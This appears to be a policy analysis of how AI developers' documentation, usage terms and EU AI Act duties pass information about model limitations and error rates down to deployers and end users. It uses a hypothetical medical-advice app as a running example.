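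This result applies only to some kinds of limit. A warning such as "this model sometimes invents doses" can pass through four companies without losing accuracy if each one copies it, but accuracy is lost when a company calculates its own figure from its suppliers' estimates. The company could avoid this loss by testing the combined system directly, but the authors estimate that sending so many queries to the suppliers' models could increase API costs by multiple orders of magnitude. A law that required explanations from such systems would have to either allow only short chains or require more precision from the companies at the start of the chain.

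### How a true error rate can mislead

A correct number can still mislead when a deployer moves it to a product page. Suppose Quillwort tests its finished app on questions from real users and finds a serious error in 2% of the answers. It then advertises the app as "98% accurate" on its store page.

Someone who asks ten questions cares about the chance of getting at least one bad answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, and errors are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. For someone who asks 50 questions, it is about 64%.

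Errors in a real app are unlikely to be independent. A user with a rare condition may ask ten related questions, all of which the model handles badly. If errors always clustered this way, a user's chance of seeing at least one would stay at 2%, but the unlucky users would get only wrong answers. With any pattern of errors, the chance over ten questions is between 2% and 20%. If 1,000 users ask ten questions each, they will get about 200 wrong answers in total, however the errors are distributed. Those answers could be spread across about 183 people, as they would be if errors were independent, or they could all go to the same 20. The app would be "98% accurate" in both cases, although those 20 users might reasonably stop using it.

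The rate per answer suits a developer's technical documents, because a programmer choosing between models expects to process thousands of requests. A user needs something closer to "nearly one in five people who ask ten questions will get at least one seriously wrong answer", provided Quillwort's tests support the assumption that errors are independent. It would also help to say which questions most often get seriously wrong answers.

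### What deployers gain by claiming more

Legal research tools are the best-known case of overclaiming. Language models had become notorious for inventing court cases, so lawyers had good reason to pay for a tool that wouldn't. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, all of which used retrieval, more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

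Retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising would have led a lawyer to expect. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis could reply that its promise covered only the links, and that a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. A hurried lawyer would probably not have read the promise so narrowly. Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday work. They also date from 2024 and describe products built on models that are now long out of date.

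Newer tests are more favorable to the technology. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared three specialized legal research tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers. All four products scored higher overall than the lawyers. The test did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products from the earlier study, so it can't show how much those have improved. ChatGPT's overall score was close to those of the specialized tools, which raises doubts about the claim that specialized tools work better than general ones. A deployer that charges more for a specialized product has a reason not to publicize that result.

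A survey of AI agents gives broader evidence of what product makers leave out. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as buying things through a web browser. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They found no public information for 17% of all entries and 56% of those about safety (135 of 240). Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, and most did not by default tell users or third parties that they were AI.

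Comparing these figures with the Transparency Index is risky because the two projects covered different questions. But OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four developers that published risk tests at release, so an agent built on their models usually comes with a public assessment of the underlying model. That assessment may cover little of what happens when a product gives the model access to a user's email or bank account. Staufer and colleagues recorded only information specific to the agent. A blank entry means they found nothing public, and the company may well have run tests without publishing the results.

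Most of these companies can't convincingly blame a shortage of staff. The researchers chose agents that attracted a lot of public interest or came from prominent or highly valued companies. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The developers' own disclosures suggest that commercial incentives are one reason. Wan and colleagues note that good capability scores help a company sell its model, whereas published risks could expose it to lawsuits. They also found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven selling to both businesses and consumers. Four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Still, the explanation offered is plausible: business customers take on some of the model's risks and therefore ask about them. Quillwort's users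 can't negotiate and are unlikely to compare health apps by how candidly each describes its mistakes, so a frank notice could lose sales even if it prevented harm. Fines for false accuracy claims discourage some exaggeration, but a deployer can avoid most of the risk of a fine by giving no figure.

### What better documents could fix

Some information is missing only because nobody has asked for it. When the Transparency Index team sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost ten points. With a standard form, everyone would answer the same questions. Chae and colleagues have drafted a "safety card" for open-weight models that records which other models and data shaped the system, how it behaved under realistic misuse, and where its safeguards failed. They acknowledge that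 mandatory disclosures to consumers often fail, but expect the card to work better because its readers are technically skilled.

However, companies can choose not to fill in a form. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that commercial developers can disclose nearly everything on the list, so much of what other companies leave out is probably left out by choice. IBM may find openness easier because it sells mainly to businesses, so different incentives may also explain part of the gap.

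License conflicts look easier to repair. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests licenses compatible with everything a project uses, and it found at least one such license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. *Don't Trust the Label* proposes that Hugging Face and GitHub show the upstream license next to the project's own and warn when the two conflict. Either measure would show the restrictions to more people but wouldn't make them comply. For rights holders who need compliance, *Don't Trust the Label* recommends adding a contract or controlling who can download the work.

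A developer's documents are less useful when the deployer has changed the product. OpenAI can't report the error rate of an app it has never seen. Quillwort could adapt a developer's test and run it on the finished app, which would be cheaper if the method were clearly described. Quillwort would still have to pay for the testing, repeat it after each update and decide to publish an unflattering result.

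A better model card would hardly have changed the advertising for the legal research tools. Everyone in the market already knew that language models invented cases, which is why "hallucination-free" was such an attractive claim. In 2023, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova showed model cards and similar documents to 19 legal experts and members of civil-society groups, and heard related worries, which they report in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* The participants feared that companies treated end users as a secondary priority, showcased their most creditable models instead of their riskiest ones, and shifted the duty of responsible use onto the public. They also thought that people relied too much on transparency to bring about change. These are perceptions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the sparse safety information about agents.

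Competition makes the problem worse for an honest deployer. If Quillwort publishes its 2% error rate and a rival with a 5% rate publishes nothing, customers may well conclude that the rival's app is safer. Quillwort would have a stronger reason to publish its rate if the rival had to publish a figure from the same test, or if large customers such as clinics refused to buy an app without one.

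## What can a developer's terms require of a deployer?

Suppose Quillwort and its rival use the same model. Both have to accept the developer's terms, directly or through a cloud host, so the developer could require both to warn users about errors, publish test results or stop calling their chatbots doctors, and it could cut off a company that refused. Developers already use this power to restrict what deployers do with their models, but much less to control what deployers tell people.

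### Who has to review the advice

Anthropic's rules on advice are more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's. Its current usage policy, which ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, lists 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out as a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a license if the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The deployer must also tell the person affected that it used AI.

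If Quillwort ran on Claude, users would have to wait for a pharmacist's approval. That would probably end the app in its present form, because people use a chat app to get an immediate answer. In other fields, Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are entirely in the person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for a reduced payment.

These rules used to cover fewer deployers. According to ConductAtlas, an earlier version that took effect on September 15, 2025 limited the high-risk requirements to "specific consumer-facing use cases". An employer that used Claude internally to rank job applicants could have argued that it had no consumer-facing product. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and it gives ranking candidates as an example. This matters for applicants, who never see the employer's software and have no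 other way to learn that it exists.

The policy has become weaker on one point. In June 2024, Anthropic required deployers in high-risk fields to disclose their use of "our services" to their customers or end users, which, read literally, means Anthropic's services. Deployers now need to disclose only that they use AI, so more people should learn that AI was involved in a decision about them, but they may not learn whose AI it was.

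OpenAI's rule on professional advice is shorter and less exact. Its 2025 policy, in a copy stored by Databricks, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The current version prohibits building or offering AI tools that give other people such advice. The new wording applies more clearly to deployers than to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease. But OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". Having a pharmacist help design Quillwort and check a sample of its answers each week might satisfy OpenAI's rule, but would not satisfy Anthropic's.

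OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and medicine without human review. Its usage policies do not require the deployer to tell the person affected that AI was involved.

The ban on implied credentials was not in the 2025 policy, and it is easy to miss because OpenAI's summary for customers, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not mention it. The closest entry is a line about clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses".

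Google leaves more of these choices to the deployer, which decides which "safety settings and factuality tools" suit its product. But its Gemini API terms prohibit medical advice, use in clinical practice, and any use that a medical-device regulator oversees. The terms also bind customers to a separate policy on prohibited uses.

Google is much more specific about how deployers display its own search results, which Gemini can use as a basis for answers through Grounding with Google Search. Unless Google agrees otherwise, a deployer that uses this feature must show the answer together with Google's suggested searches. It may not alter the answer, mix other content into it, or place anything between a link and the page it leads to. The same document warns deployers that the service may provide inaccurate content, but it doesn't require them to pass the warning on. A deployer that wanted to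 do so would have to put the warning beside the answer, because inserting it into the text could break the display rules.

### What users have to be told

The table below compares Anthropic's usage policy and its terms for schools, OpenAI's usage policies and service terms, and Google's Gemini API terms.

| Duty of the deployer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a person review high-risk advice | Yes, before delivery | "Appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional | No review rule, but medical advice is prohibited |
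| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Yes, for consumer chatbots and high-risk advice | For some features, such as synthetic voices | No |
| Name the model | No | No | No |
| Warn users that answers may be wrong | Yes, in the terms for schools | No | No |
| Keep claims about the product accurate | No specific rule | For custom GPTs | No |
| Get approval before reselling access | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |

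Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* require a school that buys access to warn its staff not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them, because they may be false, incomplete, misleading or out of date. Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms required business customers to give the same warning to their "users", which included their own customers and other end users. Under those terms, Quillwort would have had to warn the person asking about a missed tablet.

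The warning to check facts is the same for every model and product, and it doesn't indicate which facts a given model tends to get wrong. The clause also doesn't specify where the notice must appear, so a deployer might put it in terms of service that few users open.

An undated Anthropic agreement in Law Insider's *Common use of Notice to Users Clause in Contracts* has a better clause. It required the customer to notify users through its own platform, in a form "sufficient for them to understand" the limits it listed. One was that output may seem accurate because it is detailed but still contain serious errors. This warning is useful to a layperson because it describes what a mistake looks like. Someone who reads that a medicine peaks "after 2.4 hours" may well trust the figure because of the decimal point.

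Anthropic has also given itself few ways to enforce the notice. The school terms allow it to suspend a customer for breaking the law, the usage policy or the restrictions on copying and resale. They don't list the clause on notices among those grounds, or among the breaches for which the customer must pay Anthropic's legal costs. Anthropic could still end the contract if the customer didn't correct a serious breach within 30 days, but it would have to think a missing notice was worth losing a customer over.

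Meta's license for its open-weight Llama models requires deployers to disclose known dangers of their AI systems to end users. These dangers could include far more than invented facts. The requirement applies to the deployer's own system, so a company that had fine-tuned the model couldn't simply copy Meta's warnings. Its weakness is that it covers only known dangers, and a company that never tests its product will know of few.

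None of these clauses requires a deployer to repeat the limits in the model card. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 review of 30 developers' policies, Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licenses and terms of service generally don't refer to them. Calling a use out of scope in a card therefore doesn't prohibit it the way listing it in the policy does. A developer that put "not tested for pediatric doses" only in its card would be advising deployers without binding them.

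### Accurate advertising and custom GPTs

OpenAI has a rule that would deal with Quillwort's store page, but it applies to GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, rather than to apps that use the API. OpenAI's service terms require the builder to ensure that everything published about a GPT is "at all times, complete, accurate, and not misleading". If this rule covered apps that use the API, Quillwort would have to remove "as reliable as your own doctor" and correct the name of the model. The word "complete" could also require it to mention errors.

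The more general bans on deception might cover an extreme case. Anthropic prohibits using its services to develop or promote deceptive products, and OpenAI prohibits using its services for deceit. But these rules seem aimed at scams, and a company that describes a working health app too favorably could reasonably argue that it isn't running one.

Contracts can discourage a deployer from naming its model. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 (replaced in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas), neither OpenAI nor the customer could use the other's name in marketing, or make a public statement about their relationship, without written permission each time. "Powered by GPT-6 Astra" doesn't include OpenAI's name, but it does reveal the relationship, so a careful lawyer at Quillwort might have advised leaving it out. OpenAI could have improved matters by giving permission only to deployers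 whose claims it had checked.

### Which terms reach the user, and which costs come back

Flow-down clauses appear in developers' contracts as well as in open-weight licenses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred the customer from violating OpenAI's policies or permitting its end users to violate them, and made the customer responsible for everything users did through its app. Anthropic's 2024 terms required only "reasonable efforts" to make users comply. OpenAI's current rules on synthetic voices are stricter. A deployer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and must require its end users to do the same.

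Most of the terms that developers require deployers to pass on to users are restrictions on use. Quillwort's user might have to promise not to write malware with the app or use it for harassment, while Quillwort has no duty to tell the user that the model can invent drug interactions. Developers can also require deployers to give users information, as the duty to disclose synthetic speech shows.

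The developer's policy may also not be the one that applies to a particular deployer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer's order form took priority over all other documents, and the usage policies came last. Policy updates generally didn't affect orders that both companies had already signed. According to OpenAI's summary of the November 2026 changes, existing agreements also continue to apply. A company that signed a year's order in September 2026 may therefore have a case for keeping its "Dr" until renewal. Anthropic's terms for customers of the reseller Carahsoft also fixed some documents at the start of an order, by attaching Anthropic's service-specific terms to it.

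Klyman is also concerned that a developer can negotiate a private contract that allows what its public policy prohibits, leaving outsiders to think nobody uses the model in the prohibited field. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to make exceptions, though Anthropic's policy mentions them only for certain government customers. Someone who checks Quillwort against the policy on OpenAI's website may therefore be using the wrong rules.

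An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. Suppose Quillwort had bought access directly from OpenAI on the May 2025 terms, and a user who took a wrong dose on the app's advice sued Quillwort and won $300,000. Quillwort would have to pay the award itself, because OpenAI's indemnity covers intellectual-property claims, not claims over wrong answers.

Quillwort could try to recover some of the money by suing for breach of contract. But OpenAI supplied the service "as is", apart from a promise that it would materially match its documentation, and made the customer solely responsible for checking that output was accurate enough for its purpose. The agreement defined documentation to include what OpenAI makes publicly available, so a system card might count. Even if Quillwort proved that the model didn't match the card, OpenAI's liability would normally be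 capped at $40,000, the amount Quillwort had paid in the past year. The agreement also excluded most indirect losses, so Quillwort might recover even less.

If the user sues OpenAI instead, Quillwort could still end up paying. It had promised to cover third-party claims related to its application, including OpenAI's legal fees, and the $40,000 limit did not apply to that promise.

Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. In the commercial terms that ConductAtlas quotes, the customer covers claims related to its own or its users' inputs or data, and claims related to use that violates certain rules, including the usage policy. A deployer that has followed the policy would have a better chance of not having to pay, though Anthropic could argue that a claim about a bad answer is "related to" the input that produced it. Rewarding compliance seems better for users, because a deployer that pays for every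 claim regardless of its conduct saves less by following the rules.

An indemnity also gives OpenAI less financial reason to check what Quillwort tells people, because Quillwort pays for the harm. But if the award were $3 million and Quillwort went bankrupt, OpenAI would recover little of it. A developer therefore has the most reason to supervise its poorest customers, who also bring in the least money.

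### Why the user can't enforce the contract

Suppose Quillwort had agreed to Anthropic's 2024 terms and had never shown the required warning. The warning was meant for users like the one who took the wrong dose, but Quillwort would have made its promise to Anthropic, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Courts often make an exception when the parties intended to give someone else a right, but companies can rule this out in writing. OpenAI's 2025 agreement did so with a clause denying third parties any right or cause of action.

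Companies understandably include such a clause because, without it, a developer with thousands of deployers could face claims from millions of people it had never dealt with, under a contract it had priced for a few. But the clause also means that only the developer can enforce the duty to warn, and the developer loses little when a deployer ignores it. The user has to rely on the terms Quillwort itself wrote, or on consumer and liability law.

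### Clauses that would close the gap

Six clauses would cover most of what is missing. Two of them adapt wording that Anthropic and OpenAI have already used.

| Clause | Cost to the deployer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Show users the developer's list of limits on the screen where they read answers | Screen space and perhaps some sales | Writing a short list for each model and its main uses |
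| Keep all published claims complete, accurate and not misleading, and support any performance figure with a test of the finished product | Repeating the test after major changes | Little, unless it checks the claims |
| Name the model and link to its card | Revealing its supplier | Its name appears on products it does not control |
| Register each product's name, web address and intended users | A form for each product, and telling a possible competitor about its plans | Staff to maintain the record, and a weaker excuse that it did not know |
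| Pass on corrections: the developer notifies deployers, who update their claims within 14 days | Checking claims against each correction | Tracking who uses which model |
| Let users enforce the clauses on limits and accurate claims against the deployer | Lawsuits and insurance | Some customers may choose another developer |

The clause on accurate claims achieves the most for the least money. Not comparing an app with a doctor costs nothing, and a small deployer could avoid the expense of testing by publishing no performance figures. But if "complete" turned out to have a narrow meaning, the clause wouldn't force Quillwort to volunteer its failings. The first clause is there for that reason. The developer would have to do some of the work, because the people who ran the tests can condense a system card with dozens of results into two lines better than Quillwort can.

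The fifth clause addresses a gap in the developer's obligations. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required it to notify customers when an update materially reduced what the service could do. It probably would not have required a notice when OpenAI corrected the health scores in its GPT-6 Astra card, because the model had not changed. A deployer that had copied the original scores could have kept advertising them in good faith.

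These clauses would also have to bind cloud hosts and resellers, and require them to put the same terms in their own contracts. The developer should be able to suspend a deployer for breaking any of the clauses. Anthropic's school terms don't provide for suspension when a deployer breaks the clause on notice to users.

A developer that was the only one to adopt all of these terms might lose business. Deployers that dislike the warnings could switch to another model, just as Quillwort's customers might switch to a less candid app. The right for users to sue would be the hardest term to get deployers to accept, so a developer could reasonably start with the others. Several large developers could adopt the clause on accurate claims without much risk, since few deployers would want to admit that they left over a ban on misleading people.

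### From application review to monitoring

OpenAI used to examine products before they went live. The changelog attached to its usage policies shows how specific the rules were. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November 2021 its guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed. In March 2022 it reorganized the document around "App Review".

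OpenAI then ended the system within about two weeks. On October 25, 2022, it announced that deployers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, provided they complied with its policies. On November 9, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it dropped the requirement to register applications at all and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods.

The changelog doesn't explain the decision. Likely reasons are the cost of hiring more reviewers as applications increase and the delay for honest deployers. Review was also limited because a deployer could rewrite its store page the day after approval. Still, registration gave OpenAI a record that linked an account to a product. Without such a record, a developer may not know which customer to contact about a misleading advertisement or which product is behind worrying traffic.

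Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has again required companies to get its review and approval before they run a "model-access intermediary platform" or any other service that gives third parties direct access to its models. A company does not need approval merely because its application uses an OpenAI model to power a feature. The rule therefore covers a routing service that sells access to OpenAI's models, but not Quillwort.

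Supervising a chain by approving intermediaries takes less work than approving each app, because there are far fewer intermediaries. OpenAI could approve only those that verify their customers, keep their copies of its policies current and help it find banned companies that return under another name. OpenAI doesn't say in the policy whether it will ask for any of this. Approving a host also gives OpenAI no information about the products that the host's customers sell.

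Other developers treat intermediaries differently. Anthropic prohibits reselling or relaying access to Claude through unauthorized means, and specifically mentions services that misrepresent the product being used. Under its May 2024 terms, Google allowed customers to use Gemini only directly or in services they offered directly to end users, and prohibited using it to power another API. That would have ruled out most routing services, but the clause is not in the March 2026 terms.

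### What a developer can and can't see

Developers now rely on monitoring instead of review, so a rule's effectiveness depends on how likely they are to notice a violation. A developer that provides its own API can record the text that goes in and out. Google, for instance, logs the prompts and responses of paying Gemini customers for a limited time, solely to detect violations of its prohibited-use policy and to meet legal obligations. Prompts include the deployer's system instructions, so a log of this kind for Quillwort would contain the name Dr Quill and the instruction to sound confident.

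| What the developer wants to know | Where the evidence is | In the API traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the app pose as a doctor? | System prompt and answers | Usually |
| Does it advise on one person's dose? | Questions and answers | Yes |
| Did a qualified person review the advice? | In the deployer's office, after the model has replied | No |
| Do users know that it is AI? | The product's screen | Only if the model tells them |
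| Does the advertising overstate its ability? | Store page | No |
| Does the store page name the right model? | Store page and traffic | In part |

The rules that protect users best are often the hardest to monitor. Anthropic requires a review and a notice, but the review happens after the answer has left its servers, and the notice appears on a screen it doesn't control. A log of the conversation would look the same whether a pharmacist read the answer first or Quillwort sent it straight to the user. Anthropic could ask, because its terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use, but it first needs a reason to suspect a particular customer.

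Advertising is easier to check, since anyone can read a store page. A developer that knew a product's name could compare the page with the model card in a few minutes, or have a model do it. OpenAI could also catch the false "Powered by GPT-6 Astra" claim, because its records would show that most of Quillwort's questions went to GPT-5.6 Luna. It would only need to link the account to the advertisement, which a registration form would let it do.

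An intermediary can further reduce what the developer sees. Under the terms for Claude on Google's cloud service (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received usage data, such as volume, but not the customer's content. Customers may have good reasons to want this, especially if they handle medical records. But Anthropic could not have discovered from a count of requests that a customer was selling unreviewed medical advice. It would have had to rely on Google, complaints or its own questions to the customer.

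OpenAI has an accuracy rule for custom GPTs and holds most of the evidence needed to enforce it. Its servers store each GPT's name, description, instructions and conversations. It could check automatically whether a GPT described as a "licensed therapist" breaks the ban on implied credentials. It can remove any GPT at any time without notice, and users can report violations inside ChatGPT. But the service terms only give OpenAI the right to act and don't commit it to check anything. In the terms, OpenAI advises users to use only GPTs that they "know and trust", which is hard to follow for someone who has just found one by searching.

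Developers have published little about how often they enforce these rules. Klyman reports that only three of the ten developers in the 2023 Transparency Index disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users a justification when they took action. Without figures on warnings, suspensions and appeals, deployers and others can't judge how likely a developer is to act or whether the rules work.

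### When the weights are on someone else's computer

If Quillwort downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, the developer would receive no traffic and might have no record of Quillwort as a customer. The developer could still sue under the license if it learned of a violation. As of Klyman's 2024 review, though, nobody had tested in court whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in the Responsible AI Licenses, a well-known family of open licenses, and few people were being paid to try to enforce them.

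Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's review released the weights of their main models. Eight of the 30 prohibited uses in heavily regulated fields such as legal, medical and financial advice, and Klyman notes that such a ban applies to informal advice services as well as to doctors and lawyers. If a deployer runs a downloaded model, the developer would usually learn of a prohibited advice service only from the service's publicity, a complaint or a news report.

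Klyman nevertheless thinks that such restrictions can influence behavior, since most companies don't intend harm and may follow a clear rule even when nobody checks. That seems plausible for a large company whose lawyers approve every component. Such a rule is less likely to help when a programmer finds the model through a GitHub project whose license no longer mentions the restrictions. Klyman also warns that close monitoring could invade users' privacy and lead models to refuse more harmless requests. A developer of downloadable models would first have to stop people from running them where it can't monitor them.

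## What information does the law require to be passed on?

A developer's terms seldom require a deployer to tell users about a model's limits, and when they do, users generally can't enforce them. The law can impose duties that neither company has agreed to. The EU AI Act requires disclosure at every step from the developer to people who never see the model, such as job applicants. But most of what companies must disclose about limits goes to other companies, and the people at the end of the chain mainly learn that someone used AI.

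### What a developer owes a company like Quillwort

If Quillwort sold its app in the EU, it would be a downstream provider, and OpenAI would owe it information about GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to document it for companies that intend to build on it. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The article doesn't limit this duty to direct customers, so Quillwort could invoke it even though it buys access through a cloud host.

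The minimum contents are less helpful because they don't include known limitations or error rates. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture and size, accepted formats, license, and the type and origin of its training data. OpenAI could complete every item without telling Quillwort that the model invents drug interactions in long conversations. That would arguably breach the general duty, since Quillwort can't understand the model's limits without knowing this. But a regulator can spot a blank entry on a form far more easily than it can prove that a company's understanding was inadequate.

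Developers must also keep a fuller file on how they tested the model and what the tests found, but they have to show it only to regulators who request it. The largest developers publish many of their test results in system cards, so this limit matters most to a company that builds on a model from a less open developer.

A developer can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which signatories can fill in or replace with their own record of the same information. They must update the record when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. They also publish contact details for information requests. If a downstream provider asks for further information that it needs to understand the model's limits or comply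 with the Act, the signatory must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional.

This right to ask may be more useful than the form. Quillwort could write to a signatory and ask how often its model gets children's doses wrong. The developer might answer that the figure is a trade secret, or that it has never measured this, since nothing in the chapter obliges it to run a new test. Even the second answer would be useful, because Quillwort would then know that it had to do the testing itself. The right helps little with a weakness that nobody at Quillwort has thought to ask about.

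Quillwort may also have to keep the answer confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a web copy of the same document, includes an introductory note requiring recipients of information from the form to respect its confidentiality, particularly where it contains trade secrets. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the form but doesn't require it. A plain warning such as "often wrong about children's doses" probably reveals no secret, even if the underlying test data would, but a small company with a cautious lawyer might still prefer to print nothing.

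Article 53 exempts developers from these documentation requirements if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful ones. So a company that builds on a small downloadable model may have no right under Article 53 to documentation of the model's limits. It would have to rely on the model card, and Chae and colleagues found that the safety section of such a card is often a broad disclaimer.

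### What Article 50 tells the public

Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must be clear and appear from the start of the first interaction. A provider can leave it out if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly, so an app that introduces itself with a human-sounding name and title, such as Dr Quill, would have trouble relying on it.

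The Commission expects the notice to help people "calibrate their trust". It can't help them much, because "You are talking to an AI" is enough to comply. The notice doesn't have to name the model, mention errors or list the uses that the developer prohibits. Article 50's other duties also require organizations to disclose that AI is present, but not how well it works. Companies must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and organizations that publish deepfakes must label them. An organization that uses AI to recognize emotions must tell the people exposed to it, but doesn't have to tell them why.

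The rule on chatbots covers only systems that communicate directly with people, so it does not apply to a program that ranks job applications in the background.

### What the Commission can enforce now

Developers' duties under Article 53 began on August 2, 2025. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them during the first year, but now it can. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand information, evaluate a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that signs the Code can still be fined, but the AI Office will take commitments made under the Code into account when setting the amount. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

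Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This extension would cover GPT-4o, the 2024 model that powered the Kumma bear, but it does not cover GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. A company that stays with an older model to save money may therefore wait longer for the model's documentation.

Different authorities usually supervise the model and the product. National authorities enforce Article 50 against most companies, including Quillwort, while the AI Office checks OpenAI's documentation. The AI Office supervises both only in certain cases, mainly when the same company makes the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, extended this to cases where the model and the system come from different companies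 in the same group.

A national authority must request the model's documentation through the AI Office, and may request only items strictly necessary to its task. It would hardly need the model's test results to check whether Quillwort displays an AI notice. So the authority responsible for Quillwort's screen would normally not see what OpenAI had disclosed about the model, and would have no occasion to compare that with what the screen says.

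### The duties that lawmakers postponed

The Act's more demanding rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates appear in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

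| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model (Article 53) | Developer to companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for older models |
| Notice that the user is dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider of the product to the person using it | August 2, 2026 |
| Instructions that state accuracy and limits (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system to the organization using it | December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
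| Written agreement on information and access (Article 25) | Supplier and provider of a high-risk system to each other | Same as Article 13 |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) | Organization using the system to the person it affects | December 2, 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Organization using the system to the person it affects | August 2, 2026, but of doubtful effect before December 2027 |

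The instructions for use will contain much of what is missing from Annex XII. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, they must state the accuracy the provider measured, the known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions are for the organization using the system, which EU law calls the deployer. Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must follow them, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if following the instructions may create a risk.

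Providers need their suppliers' cooperation to write good instructions, so the European Commission's text of *Article 25* requires them to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free to download. It isn't clear how a developer that doesn't know who downloaded its model would sign an agreement with each company that puts it in a high-risk system.

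The July amendments added the Act's most explicit duty to disclose failures. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of that system. The original provider must then tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

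The exception is reasonable in that a company shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden, but it also gives the company an easy way to avoid disclosure. One sentence in a usage policy may be enough, and people may keep using the system in the forbidden way, as toymakers apparently did with Gemini. Anthropic allows customers to rank job candidates if a qualified person reviews the result, so it would have more difficulty claiming the exception than a competitor that banned the practice and never checked whether customers complied. The duty also applies to AI systems rather than bare models, so a company that builds on a model through an API would have to rely on Article 53 and its written agreement.

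### A job applicant at the end of the chain

These duties combine in recruitment, for example. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software and compliance staff at a bank on a system that uses another company's language model to screen applications. The system extracts information from each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the candidate and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

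To help the builders of such a system comply, the researchers converted the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One is which languages the system supports and how the builders verified the quality of any translation. Another is whether they can see the whole computation, including the parts that a third party's model performs. A bank can answer some of these questions itself, for example by removing one detail from a CV and seeing how the score changes. It could also examine the internal calculations of a downloadable model, but with a closed model it depends on what the developer discloses. The researchers haven't yet tested the questions on a system in use. Their analysis shows where the law allows information to get lost, but not how often companies lose it.

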